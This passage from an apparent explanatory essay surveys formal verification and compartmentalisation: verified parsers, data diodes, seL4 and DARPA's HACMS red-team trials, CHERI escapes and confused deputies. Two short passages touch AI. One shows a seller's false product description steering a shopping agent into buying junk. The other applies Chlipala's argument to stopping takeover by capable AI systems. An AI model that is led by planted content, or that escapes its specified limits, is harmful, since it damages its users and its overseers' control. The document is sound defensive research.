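| Proved code | none in CompCert's optimisation passes or lean-zip; one in libcrux, according to Symbolic Software | a critic's review |
| Specification, wrong or missing | three in Fonseca's study; two in HACL*; two in libcrux, according to Symbolic Software; the SSH field order; the FrodoKEM encoder | code review, test values, and a trial against OpenSSH |
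| Unverified neighbour | CompCert's front end; eleven in Fonseca's study; lean-zip's archive reader; HACL*'s added C code; libcrux's fallback and wrapper | random testing, code review and users' reports |
| Runtime or hardware | Lean's memory allocation; Spectre and Rowhammer, for software such as seL4 | fuzzing and hardware research |
| Proof checker and tools | two in Fonseca's study; Lean's kernel; Lean's compiled string function | code review and deliberate forgery |

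The table omits the bugs that OSS-Verify found, because Claude patched them before completing the proofs. It also omits Lim and colleagues' example, because they invented the library.

The first row is nearly empty partly by definition. If a program lacks a property that someone has proved, the fault must lie in something the proof relied on, so it belongs in another row. The rows can still show which kinds of failure occur in practice. Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a missing size check or code that nobody had run on the right machine. Engineers could have verified lean-zip's archive reader with the methods they used on the rest of the program. The forged proofs took far more ingenuity, and nobody has linked either Lean bug to a flaw in a real verified program.

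Missing specifications are harder to address, because extending a proof to more code doesn't show which requirements are absent. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program they have proved. That would have told users of Philipp's SSH code that its proofs covered only run-time errors, though it wouldn't fix anything by itself.

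The table doesn't give failure rates. Researchers are more likely to write about a verified program when they find a bug in it, which probably makes verified software look worse than it is. On the other hand, several of the reports come from companies that sell verified software or verification services, and they have an incentive to say that a bug was outside the verified part.

Engineers usually start by verifying parts that have a clear mathematical description, such as compression or encryption, and leave unverified the code that deals with files, networks and different kinds of computer. That code would probably have more bugs even if nobody had verified anything. The published OSS-Verify proofs are also a selected group. EconoTimes reports that Claude could not complete proofs for some targets, and that Anthropic published proofs only for targets that needed no changes to their code.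 Those libraries may well be better written than the rest.

Most of these tests were also fairly modest. The lean-zip trial took a weekend, and users who weren't looking for attacks reported many of HACL*'s bugs. Attackers with a large budget might find more flaws in every row, including the first.

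## Small verified interfaces as a reply

Many of the known flaws in verified software were in unverified code beside the proved part, often code that handled files or network messages. This suggests keeping the boundary small, choosing an input format simple enough to describe exactly, and verifying the code that reads it. No other code touches the raw input, so the rest of the program receives only values that the verified code has accepted.

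Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that the alternative to proof, patching bugs as they are found, is getting worse. With help from AI models, including Claude Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, which sells verification, expects defenders who rely on patching to lose, because attackers need only one bug. It calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need". The specification errors in HACL* show that this is too optimistic, but one serious argument for proof doesn't depend on getting every detail of the specification right.

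### Chlipala's argument

Adam Chlipala, who also worked on the Granite processor proof, argues in *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* that the specification for a security proof does not have to list every attack, which would include attacks nobody has invented.

1. The program provably meets its specification, whatever input arrives.
2. The specification forbids at least one behaviour, called BAD, that somebody could write as a program for the same machine.
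3. Suppose some input let an attacker install and run any code they liked.
4. The attacker could then install the program for BAD.
5. The system would do something the specification forbids, which contradicts the first premise. So no such input exists.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the correct sum for every request, or only that every output be positive. Even the weaker specification rules out code injection, because an attacker who could run their own code could make the service return 0.

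Let B(i) be the system's behaviour on input i, and S the set of behaviours the specification allows. The proof establishes that B(i) is in S for every i. Full code injection would mean that for every program q, some input i makes the system behave like q. If at least one program's behaviour is outside S, these two statements can't both be true.

The argument is valid regardless of how the attacker gets in. A buffer overflow, a computer built from drawing commands and a technique invented in 2040 would all let the attacker return 0. Böhme's unknown unknowns are less of a problem for this kind of attack because the engineer needs to know only one thing that the system must never do, not the attack itself.

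### What an attacker can do with positive numbers

Many attackers need much less than full code injection. Suppose a bug makes the service answer one customer with another customer's total. That total is positive, so the service still meets the looser specification and the proof is still valid. The stricter specification would exclude the bug, because it requires each answer to be the sum of the numbers in that request.

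An attacker's code can even run inside a service that meets the looser specification. If the last step, which the attacker can't reach, replaces any output below 1 with 1, the service outputs only positive numbers whatever the earlier code does, so a proof doesn't need to examine that code. An attacker who takes over the earlier code can read every request and send out what they find, encoded as positive numbers. They still can't make the service return 0, so this doesn't refute Chlipala, but it does mean that "no arbitrary code" applies to the system as a whole and not to each part.

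A service that never answers also meets the looser specification, since it never outputs a non-positive number. One crafted request could therefore stop a service permanently without violating the specification. The ten-wire calculator had the same gap until its specification gave each user a fixed turn.

The proof's model also has to be able to describe the forbidden behaviour, and the machine has to work as the model assumes. A proof about source code doesn't cover an attack on the runtime underneath, as happened with lean-zip. Even a proof about machine code may leave out the network card, which often has a small processor of its own. An attacker who took over the card could send spam from it while the main processor kept returning correct sums. Chlipala accepts that people sometimes overlook a whole dimension of the specification, such as whether secrets leak through timing.

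Chlipala extends the argument to stored data, sensor processing and the data that trains a learned component. The argument is that if an attacker can tamper with one of these, either it wasn't important or the attacker can use it to break the specification. This leaves out tampering that does harm without breaking the specification. Suppose a thermostat's only rule is that the boiler must be off when the room is above 30 degrees. An attacker who could raise the readings, but not lower them, could keep the boiler off and leave the house freezing without breaking the rule.

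Chlipala's sensor example involves a weakness in signal processing, which is part of the system. The argument doesn't extend to a lit match beside the sensor, because in that case the system correctly processes a real reading.

How much the argument protects people therefore depends on how tight the specification is. Chlipala imagines an online shopping agent with a bug that keeps repeating its last order. The bug would violate both a rule that the user must approve every order and a much looser rule that no order may exceed the credit limit. But if the looser rule is the only one and the limit is $2,000, a seller can still use a false product description to get the agent to spend $1,900 on junk.

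The same difficulty affects Chlipala's hope of using the argument to protect very capable AI systems. Chlipala expects people to give such systems so much latitude that a concise specification won't be possible, but thinks any useful specification would still forbid something and so prevent a takeover. That seems right for takeovers by code injection, if someone can prove that the system meets the specification. Chlipala also notes that nobody can yet prove in advance that learned components won't behave in surprising ways.

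### Parsers that come with proofs

EverParse, a set of tools from Microsoft Research, generates parsers and proofs that they are correct. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

1. An engineer describes the format in a language called 3D, which looks like the type definitions in C but allows conditions on the values.
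2. EverParse translates the description into F*, a programming language designed for proof, and checks that its arithmetic can't overflow.
3. It generates a parser in C and proves automatically that the parser matches the description.
4. The engineer replaces the old handwritten parser with the new one.

A simple picture format might use two bytes for the width, two for the height, and three bytes of colour for each pixel. The parser has to confirm that the file contains 3 × width × height bytes of colour. For a picture whose listed size is 37,838 pixels square, that is 4,295,142,732 bytes, just past the 32-bit limit, so a calculation in 32-bit numbers wraps around to 175,436. A file with only that many bytes of colour would pass the check, and later code that relied on the width and height would read far past the end of the data. EverParse would reject a format description containing this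 calculation until the engineer added a condition that prevents the overflow, such as a limit of 10,000 pixels on each side.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) states the main guarantee precisely. For every string of bytes b and every length ℓ,

V(b, ℓ) = true ⇔ |b| ≥ ℓ and the fields in the first ℓ bytes of b satisfy C,

where V is the generated parser and C is the set of conditions in the description. The double arrow means that the parser rejects every malformed input and accepts every valid one. In this case C also contains rules about who may access what, so the parser rejects forbidden requests along with malformed ones. But the theorem is only about bytes. If a request states the sender's role, something else has to establish that the sender really has it.

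Microsoft uses EverParse in Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines on one computer. A component called Virtual Switch, which runs in the host's kernel, passes network messages between these machines and the outside world. Any of the virtual machines may belong to an attacker. Some messages are in memory that the host shares with the sender, so the sender can change a message while the host is reading it. A careless parser might check that a stated length of 100 is safe, then read the length again before copying, after the attacker has changed it to 60,000. EverParse proves that its parser never reads the same byte twice. An attacker therefore gains nothing by changing a byte partway through, because they could have sent the changed message in the first place.

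For Virtual Switch, the tools generated more than 23,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of 3D in 82 seconds. The new parsers met the requirement to add no more than 2% to the processor time per byte, and in some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code because they avoided some copying. *EverParse*, a later overview by Ramananandro, reports that every network packet passing through Hyper-V now goes through these parsers, on Windows 10 and 11 and in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

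A separate security team reviewed and fuzzed the parsers and found no bugs in them. Several fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected everything they generated. Microsoft hasn't published the full details, but this is good evidence from a product that attackers have strong reasons to target. The remaining risk is in the unverified code behind the parsers. The testers began using the 3D descriptions to generate valid messages, because only those could reach that code. Swamy and colleagues say that verified parsing alone gives no end-to-end assurance about Virtual Switch.

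Nested formats are harder to handle safely, because a parser may use more memory at each level and the attacker chooses the depth. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner et al., 2025) presents verified code that handles CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, with a fixed amount of stack memory. The paper also proves that a strict version of CBOR has exactly one encoding for each value, so nobody can change a message's bytes without changing its meaning. The code was about twice as fast as QCBOR, a widely used unverified library, at finding entries in a large table, but almost three times slower at writing large arrays.

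### A lightbulb and a hardware wallet

A verified parser leaves the rest of the program unproved, but for a small device engineers can prove nearly everything. Chlipala mentions a simple internet-connected device whose specification describes only how its network protocol should work, which is enough to guarantee that no crafted packet can make the device join a botnet. The device is apparently a lightbulb controller, which accepts commands over an Ethernet card according to a PLDI talk summary (2020). *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) represents the controller's application, device drivers, compiler and processor as a single mathematical object in the proof assistant Coq, with one proof of correctness.

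When all the layers are proved together, the software proof doesn't have to assume that the compiler and processor design are correct, and adjacent layers can't be proved against different specifications of the interface between them. The proof still doesn't cover the Ethernet card or the manufactured chip. Whether a stranger can switch on the light depends on whether the specification requires authentication.

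*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies a server with no operating system against a specification of the whole system's inputs and outputs. Chlipala describes the server as a garage-door opener, and says such projects often chose code that was important but relatively simple. These projects are therefore good evidence that complete proofs are possible, but not that such proofs are practical for most products.

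Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, try to make this kind of device easier to build. (Rocq is the new name of Coq.) They write the application as one function,

step: State × Event → State × list of Effects.

An event might be a message arriving or a person pressing a button, and an effect might be showing text or sending a reply. Ordinary unverified code waits for an event, calls `step`, carries out the effects and repeats. The verified part grows as the application becomes more complex, while the unverified part should grow only when the hardware can do something new.

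Bergeron and Gorna wrote eight test programs, including a PIN counter and an updater that refuses old versions. Each had 105 to 243 lines of program and specification and 35 to 313 lines of proof. The unverified code that ran them stayed between 93 and 104 lines. They also ran an application for signing transactions on a Ledger Flex, a device that stores cryptocurrency keys. Its verified core was about 400 lines, including proofs, and its unverified Rust was about 575. This was a toy application, and a boundary of fixed size helps most when the application is large.

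One theorem about the signing application states that joining the four parsed fields (a serial number, the recipient's address, the amount and a memo) gives back the original bytes, so the parser doesn't drop or reorder anything. But a parser that put the boundary between the address and the amount one byte too late would also satisfy the theorem, and the device could then show the owner the wrong amount. The positive-number service had a similar problem, since its theorem was true but too weak to rule out an obvious harm.

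The compiler and the interpreter that runs the compiled program are still unverified, so no proof connects what the chip executes to the function in Rocq. Chlipala's argument therefore applies to the application as written but not yet to the device. The interpreter doesn't check the types of values, so a mistake in the compiler might let a crafted message put the interpreter into one of Dullien's weird states.

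The test programs run slowly. Most executed 155 to 589 times as many instructions as ordinary Rust versions, with extremes of 34 and 1,849 times. One program, which decides whether a rule allows a signature, went from about 15,000 instructions to 9 million, which takes about a fifth of a second on a chip that executes 50 million instructions a second. That delay hardly matters on a device that waits for someone to press a button, but the slowdown would be far too great for Virtual Switch.

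### One-way links and gateways

Some systems can do without an input channel. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the other has only a receiver. A power station can send its readings to an office through such a link, and no software flaw at either end will let the office send anything back through it.

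The link carries data in only one direction, so the sender can't receive an acknowledgement that its data arrived. If the link loses one packet in 1,000, a file of 10,000 packets arrives with about ten missing. Sending every packet three times reduces the chance that any are missing to about one in 100,000, provided the losses are independent, but triples the traffic. The bigger problem is that the power station still needs updates and instructions. These have to come in another way, perhaps on an engineer's laptop, which an attacker can target.

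A diode can also point inwards. A military network might import weather reports this way without being able to send secrets out through the same link. A malicious file could still get in and do damage, so this protects secrecy much better than it protects the computers.

Where data has to flow both ways, engineers can put a message gateway between the two sides. The gateway parses each message, checks the values against its rules, throws away the original bytes and writes a new message from the values. Rewriting prevents many of the parsing differences that make request smuggling possible. The semicolon that one web server ignored and another removed would never reach the second server, which would receive only headers the gateway had written.

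Even a very narrow gateway lets some information through. Suppose it passes only the thermostat's 21 valid commands, one a minute, and malware on the protected side can choose which ones to send out. Each command carries log₂ 21 (about 4.4) bits. Leaking a 256-bit key would take 59 commands, or about an hour. But leaking a large database would take years, so a narrow interface can still help a great deal.

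### What simplicity costs

Old formats are the most common obstacle. One message in Virtual Switch contains two lists, and each entry in the first gives the position and number of its entries in the second. Interleaving the lists would have been simpler, but an existing standard dictates the layout. This was the only Virtual Switch message whose format Swamy and colleagues had to check with step-by-step code in the format description, and that code made it harder to tell whether the description was right.

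Standards can also contradict themselves. Ramananandro and colleagues generated a parser for COSE, a standard for signed messages, and found two places where the standard's machine-readable description differed from its prose. Their parser rejects some messages that the standard allows, because it accepts only strict CBOR. When the only standard is an old program, engineers have to match its behavior. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon replaced the system that decides who may access data in its cloud. Before deployment, the engineers compared the new version with the old one on 10¹⁵ real samples.

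Simple formats can also make a product worse. A 12-megapixel photograph would be 36 megabytes in the simple picture format, compared with perhaps 4 as a JPEG. Few people would choose a messaging service that used nine times as much data for pictures in return for a verified decoder. People also want to open the files they already have in other formats.

Proof used to take the most effort. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that this effort grows with the square of the program's size. It starts from seL4, which took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, so 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. If engineers could split the larger program into ten independent parts, the total would fall to 200 person-years, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. This is another argument for small interfaces, though the estimate rests on very little data.

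AI has since greatly reduced the time and money that proofs take. The same article forecast that AI would most plausibly speed up the work 3 to 10 times over the next few years. F*'s *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* describes how AI agents produced a first verified version of a TLS client and server in about two weeks, for around $3,000. The result is about 45,000 lines of C, for which the square rule would predict 405 person-years. The comparison is rather unfair, because EverParse generated a third of the code, the cryptography came from HACL*, and the program supports only one common way of using TLS. Even so, the forecast speedup now looks far too low.

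Specifications haven't become easy to produce in the same way, because people still have to decide whether a specification is right. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) already called specification the new bottleneck.

| System | People need to review | Resulting program | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Switch parsers | about 5,000 lines of 3D | over 23,000 lines of C | the code that uses the messages |
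| TLS client and server | a few thousand lines of specification | about 45,000 lines of C | cryptographic security, certificate checks and a few hundred lines of C |

Agents wrote the TLS specification too. The developers checked that the program could connect to OpenSSL as both client and server, which would catch mistakes like the SSH field order. They also had agents prove that a client and server that have exchanged the same messages end up with the same keys. Both checks are sensible, but the specification could pass them even if an attacker could learn the keys. *3DGen* (2024) uses AI to write format descriptions for EverParse, and notes that the description "is still subject to audit".

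In these two systems the specification is much shorter than the program, but that isn't always so. A specification for tax software would have to contain the tax rules, which make up most of the program. The proof would then mostly show that two versions of the same rules match, and anyone who had misunderstood a rule could easily make the same mistake in both.

Companies may also decline to use verified code even after someone has paid to develop it. miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that took ten years to develop, has rarely been used. Programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with miTLS, because it offers a different set of functions.

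### Which functions fit

The table considers the simplest input that would let each function do its job.

| Function | Simplest input | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a house | one of 21 temperatures | choose a bad one with a stolen password |
| Signing a payment | address, amount and memo | persuade the owner to approve the wrong payment |
| Forwarding network messages | a header and unread contents | send harmful contents to the recipient |
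| Showing a photograph | width, height and colours | show a false picture |
| Detecting cars with lidar | a list of points | add points where there is no car |
| Answering email | ordinary language | mislead whoever reads it |
| Running web applications | programs | run any program the browser allows |

The first four can have a small verified interface, although the photograph would need much more data. For each, engineers can state what the program should do with every possible input. The remaining attacks are mostly deception or misuse, which can't let an attacker take over the machine through that interface.

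Lidar also has a simple format, so engineers could verify its parser quite easily, but this would barely help because false points can be as well formed as real ones. Email has the same problem, and no grammar describes its input language well. Browsers have to run strangers' code because web pages contain programs. Chlipala's argument could still apply to a browser if someone specified what those programs must never do, but that specification would be large, and the code implementing it would be even larger.

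Many of the functions that most need protection, such as locks, payments and industrial controls, seem to need very little input. But people like to operate them from a phone, which also displays web pages and reads email. A door lock might be proved, down to its circuit design, to accept only signed commands to open or close. If an attacker takes over the phone through its browser and can reach the signing key, they can still open the lock, even though it works exactly as specified.

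## Compartments as a reply

The phone is a danger to the proved door lock because its web browser and its signing key are in the same machine. An engineer can assume that somebody will eventually take over the browser, and keep the key where the browser can't reach it. A part confined in this way is called a compartment. On this view, some part of a useful system may always be open to attack, but engineers can limit what an attacker gains by breaching it.

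The usual rule for dividing a system is least privilege, which means giving each part access only to what it needs for its job. A phone's picture decoder needs a file to read and somewhere to put the pixels, but in an undivided program it may well also have access to the address book and the microphone, which it doesn't need. If the division works, an attacker could exploit a flaw in the decoder and the phone's owner might lose only a picture.

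### Processes, kernels and capabilities

Ordinary operating systems already divide programs into processes, which normally can't read each other's memory and instead exchange messages through the kernel. But a process usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so malware in a picture viewer can delete that person's documents. A flaw in the kernel can also remove every boundary at once, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code.

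A separation kernel is a much smaller kernel that mainly keeps parts of a system apart and allows only the channels the designer has listed. seL4 can work this way. It controls access with unforgeable tokens called capabilities. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a capability as a reference to an object combined with a set of rights over it. A program whose only capability is to send to a particular mailbox can put messages there, but can't read them or reach any other mailbox. The kernel keeps the tokens in its own memory, so a program can't create one by writing the right bytes.

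Besides the integrity and confidentiality theorems, seL4 has a proof of authority confinement, which means that no part can gain more authority than the designer's policy allows. Appel argues in *Modular Verification for Computer Security* that a kernel needs proofs of this kind because its protection mechanisms have to be correct as well as memory-safe. A kernel without a single memory error could still deliver a message to the wrong compartment.

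### One command through a drone

One example is a research quadcopter built for a DARPA program. Its flight computer controls the motors, and its mission computer communicates with the ground and runs a camera. A command from the ground passes through the mission computer's compartments in order.

1. The ground station encrypts a command to fly to a new position, in a form that only a holder of the secret key can produce.
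2. The radio component receives the bytes. It can pass messages to the cryptography component but has no keys.
3. The cryptography component decrypts the message and checks that it is genuine. It forwards only authorised commands.
4. The bus component puts the command on the wire to the flight computer.
5. The flight computer changes course.

The camera software runs on Linux inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. Its only link to the rest of the system is a message channel to the cryptography component, which sends image data to the ground.

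| Part the attacker controls | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Radio component | block or garble commands |
| Camera's virtual machine | destroy or falsify the pictures |
| Cryptography component | read the keys and send any command |
| Bus component | send any command |

The first two parts are the most exposed to outsiders, and neither lets an attacker fly the aircraft. To reach the other two, an attacker has to go through a narrow channel or break the kernel.

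### The Little Bird trials

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program tested this design on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report that the program began by giving a "Red Team" of professional penetration testers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. While the quadcopter was flying, the team told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter.

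The helicopter did no better. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team compromised it within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory problems involving third-party components. The team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. They first put the code and Linux together in one virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into several virtual machines and rewrote the critical parts to run without Linux. Proofs covered only part of the finished helicopter.

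| Part of the Little Bird | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4, on the mission computer | proved correct, and proved to enforce isolation |
| Set-up code for the compartments | partly proved |
| Communication, cryptography and mission manager | written in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, but not proved to do the right thing |
| Network component | ordinary C |
| Camera software | unverified, on standard Linux, and expected to have flaws |
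| Flight computer's operating system | VxWorks, a commercial product without such a proof |
| Geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area | proved correct |

Cofer and colleagues accepted an unverified operating system on the flight computer because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

In the program's second phase, the Red Team again had six weeks and full knowledge of the system, and failed to break in remotely. The organisers then gave it root access to the Linux compartment, which let it run any code there with full administrative control. The team destroyed the quadcopter's vision application in flight, but couldn't leave the compartment or disrupt either vehicle's flight.

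In February 2017, the Little Bird helicopter underwent two attacks in flight with a safety pilot on board. In one, a compromised device in the USB port for flight data released a virus that tried to spread from the data logger and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter across a simulated airspace boundary. Neither attack affected flight safety.

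The engineers had also added authentication and rewritten a lot of code since the first trial, so the contrast with that trial doesn't by itself show that compartments work. The root-access test is better evidence because it started with a compartment that was already compromised. It is probably the best public demonstration of compartments on a real vehicle.

But the program assumed correct hardware and excluded radio jamming. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, and Spectre, which leaks data this way, became public eleven months after the helicopter flight. If an attacker in the camera's compartment could obtain the cryptography component's key through such a leak, they could send genuine-looking commands without leaving that compartment.

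DARPA's *HACMS* overstates the result by describing the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more careful, and says the proofs are informally connected to the security analysis of the whole vehicle. The Red Team's final report found no breach of isolation in the verified components, and judged the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". The approach has since spread beyond the test vehicles. DARPA mentions satellites and self-driving trucks, and Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with its mission software.

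### Browser sandboxes

Browsers use compartments for the same reason the Little Bird does. Nobody expects the code that draws web pages to be free of flaws, so the browser runs it in a sandbox, a process with very few rights that must request files and other resources from a more privileged process. An attacker who takes over the drawing code needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Fisher and colleagues list two research projects that formally verified parts of this arrangement. Quark is a browser with a small verified kernel that handles requests from confined processes running the unverified WebKit engine. It took half a person-year and has 5,500 lines of code and proof. On ten popular websites it was 24% slower than plain WebKit. RockSalt inspects a downloaded program before the browser runs it, and rejects it if its instructions could access memory outside its own area. It has 100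 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof, and checks a million instructions a second, faster than Google's own checker.

Both projects left the large, complicated code alone and verified a small piece of code that confines it. It would be hard to persuade most users to accept Quark's slowdown, though RockSalt suggests that verification itself need not make a system slower.

### CHERI: capabilities in hardware

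Processes are an inefficient way to confine very small pieces of code, because each needs its own memory and sharing even a few bytes means sharing a whole page. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, allows many compartments inside one process. In an ordinary program, a pointer is a number giving a position in memory, and faulty code can change it to any other position. A CHERI pointer is a 128-bit capability that also contains the limits of a memory region and the permitted uses of that region. A separate bit, which programs can't set for themselves, marks the capability as valid. Code can make a capability's region smaller but never larger.

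A normal Heartbeat request containing "cat" and the minimum padding is 22 bytes long. If OpenSSL had held a capability for only those 22 bytes, the processor would have stopped the copy as soon as it went past the last one, even though the programmer had forgotten the check.

*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes the two main prototypes: Arm's server-class Morello, delivered in 2021, and CHERIoT, a Microsoft Research design for small devices. CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results* gives an average slowdown of 15.0% on an unmodified Morello with a software workaround, which implies about 28% without it. Two changes to the processor reduced the figure to 5.7%, and the project estimates 1.8 to 3.0% is possible.

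The overhead varies between programs. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) points out that doubling the size of pointers halves the number that fit in the processor's cache. A 64-byte cache line holds eight ordinary pointers or four capabilities. Programs that use many pointers therefore have the most overhead, while copying blocks of data has almost none.

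On small chips, the overhead is mainly area. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) reports that CHERIoT makes a small open-source processor core 57% larger. Ordinary memory protection already makes the same core 42% larger, so for a designer who would have included that anyway, CHERIoT adds only about 11%.

Adapting existing software to CHERI also takes work. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) found that defence teams had to do without familiar development tools, and that a common build system had trouble with 128-bit pointers on a 64-bit machine. Some code that had seemed acceptable also broke CHERI's rules.

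The protection seems to work well against memory errors. *Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025) divided a network stack on Morello into compartments, then changed programs to try to use memory outside their own compartments. The processor blocked these attempts. But a determined attacker would look for a valid capability that somebody had left accessible.

*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to escape a compartment on the two main operating systems for Morello. It assumes that one library in a program is malicious and can run any code in its own compartment. Some attacks got overly broad capabilities from the library loader, and others found old capabilities left in memory. In the final demonstration, the library obtained the main program's private key.

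The processor worked correctly in these attacks, because every capability was genuine. But one capability often leads to others. If a library can read a list, and the list contains a capability for another library's memory, the first library can read that memory and search it for more capabilities. A single leak can therefore connect two compartments completely. Guzairov and colleagues propose fixes to the operating systems, not the chip.

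### The confused deputy

A compartment can also fail without leaking anything, if an attacker tricks it into misusing a power the attacker lacks. Computer scientists call such a compartment a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company's compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

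Capabilities solve Hardy's version of the problem. If users had to supply a capability for the output file instead of its name, this user couldn't have chosen the billing file, because they had no capability for it. Capabilities don't help when the deputy receives a legitimate object with misleading contents, or when the attacker makes permitted requests in a harmful order.

In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) measured how common such weaknesses are. Their fuzzer, ConfFuzz, simulates an attacker who controls one part of a program by altering whatever that part passes to the other. They tested 25 popular applications in 39 scenarios. Some scenarios were sandboxes, which are meant to protect the program from a risky part such as an image library. Others were what they call safeboxes, which are meant to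 protect a sensitive part, such as the code holding encryption keys, from the rest of the program.

| | Scenarios | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | 31 | 379 |
| Safeboxes | 8 | 250 |
| Total | 39 | 629 |

Only three scenarios had no flaws. More than 75% had at least one flaw that let the attacker write to memory on the protected side. Every safebox had at least one flaw that let the attacker read any memory they chose, which defeats the purpose of a safebox.

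One of the OpenSSL examples is a confused deputy in almost the same form as Hardy's. An encryption function takes from its caller the memory addresses of the data, the output, and the key. A caller that isn't allowed to read a secret key can pass that key's address as the data and supply another key that it already has. The function then encrypts the secret key with the caller's key, and the caller decrypts the result.

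Lefeuvre and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.1) between the number of functions at a compartment's boundary and the number of flaws. The interface to one module of the Apache web server has a single function but 71 flaws, because that function passes a record with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers to the server's internal data. Drawing the boundary around the library inside the module gave comparable protection with 13 flaws, even though that interface has four functions. Interfaces that only send data into the confined part, such as a logging library, had no flaws because they return nothing that the rest of the program could mishandle.

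This qualifies the advice to keep interfaces small, since the complexity of the data that crosses them matters most. The drone's compartments exchange short messages, which are much easier to check than a record full of pointers.

Most of the 629 flaws came from undivided programs, where the two sides trust each other and nobody was relying on isolation between them. Engineers would have to repair these flaws if they divided the programs, though many would only cause a crash. However, 16 of the scenarios matched divisions that researchers had already proposed, mostly with no protection at the interface. ConfFuzz also found two real flaws about ten years old, one in sudo, which gives users administrative rights, and one in the existing division of the web server Nginx, though the Nginx flaw did little harm.

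### Proofs about calling unknown code

Engineers can sometimes prove that a trusted part stays safe while it calls code that nobody has examined. Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, use the example of a shop that asks a buyer's software to pay. The shop must give that software a reference to its account. Anyone with the reference can pay money in, but taking money out also requires a key. The shop's owner wants to know that the buyer's software can't empty the account during the call, whatever it does.

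1. Before the call, the buyer's software has no way to reach the key, either directly or through other objects.
2. The shop's own code never gives a key to outside code.
3. No public function reduces the balance, or makes a later reduction possible, unless the caller has the key.
4. So the balance can't fall while the buyer's software is running.

The third point is easy to get wrong. Drossopoulou and colleagues describe a version of the shop in which the withdrawal function always checks the key, but another function lets anyone replace it. A thief can install a new key and withdraw everything. The withdrawal function is safe on its own, but the two functions together are not, so the proof has to cover the whole module.

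In their notation the guarantee is roughly that

protected(a.key) ∧ a.balance ≥ b

stays true for account a and any amount b whenever outside code is running, until the call returns. It stops there because whoever made the earlier call may legitimately have the key. The proof assistant Coq checked the proof of the shop example.

*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to machine code, on a simplified processor modelled loosely on CHERI. It proves a "universal contract", a theorem that covers every possible program. The theorem states, in part, that a program can never use more authority than the capabilities it can reach. A proof about trusted code can apply this theorem at the point where that code passes control to an untrusted program. In one example, a client gets the result of a calculation from a protected component through an untrusted program,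 and any result the client accepts is still provably correct.

Engineers can use these methods to verify compartments even in a system that contains unknown code, but they must still establish which capabilities that code can reach. The malicious library on Morello was constrained by the same principle as the universal contract, and it still got the private key because it could reach too much.

### Three barriers and a shared part

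Security engineers often justify layers of compartments with a calculation. If an attacker has to get through three independent barriers and has a 0.1 chance of passing each, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1³, or 0.001.

The barriers usually have something in common, such as the kernel or the processor. If an attacker can breach the shared part with probability s, and doing so opens all three barriers, the total becomes

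P = s + (1 − s) · p³,

where p is the chance at each barrier. With s = 0.01, P is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. That is eleven times the first answer, and the shared part accounts for about 91% of it. The table repeats the calculation for stronger attackers, with made-up probabilities.

| Chance at each barrier | Chance at the shared part | All three barriers alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
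| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.169 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.756 |

The best way to spend money on defence depends on the row. Against the weakest attacker, adding a fourth barrier reduces the total only from 0.0110 to 0.0101, while halving the risk in the shared part reduces it to 0.0060. This favours verifying the kernel first, as HACMS did. In the second row, a fourth barrier helps more, reducing the total from 0.169 to 0.109, while halving the shared risk reduces it only to 0.147. In the last row neither helps much, because each barrier fails nine times out of ten.

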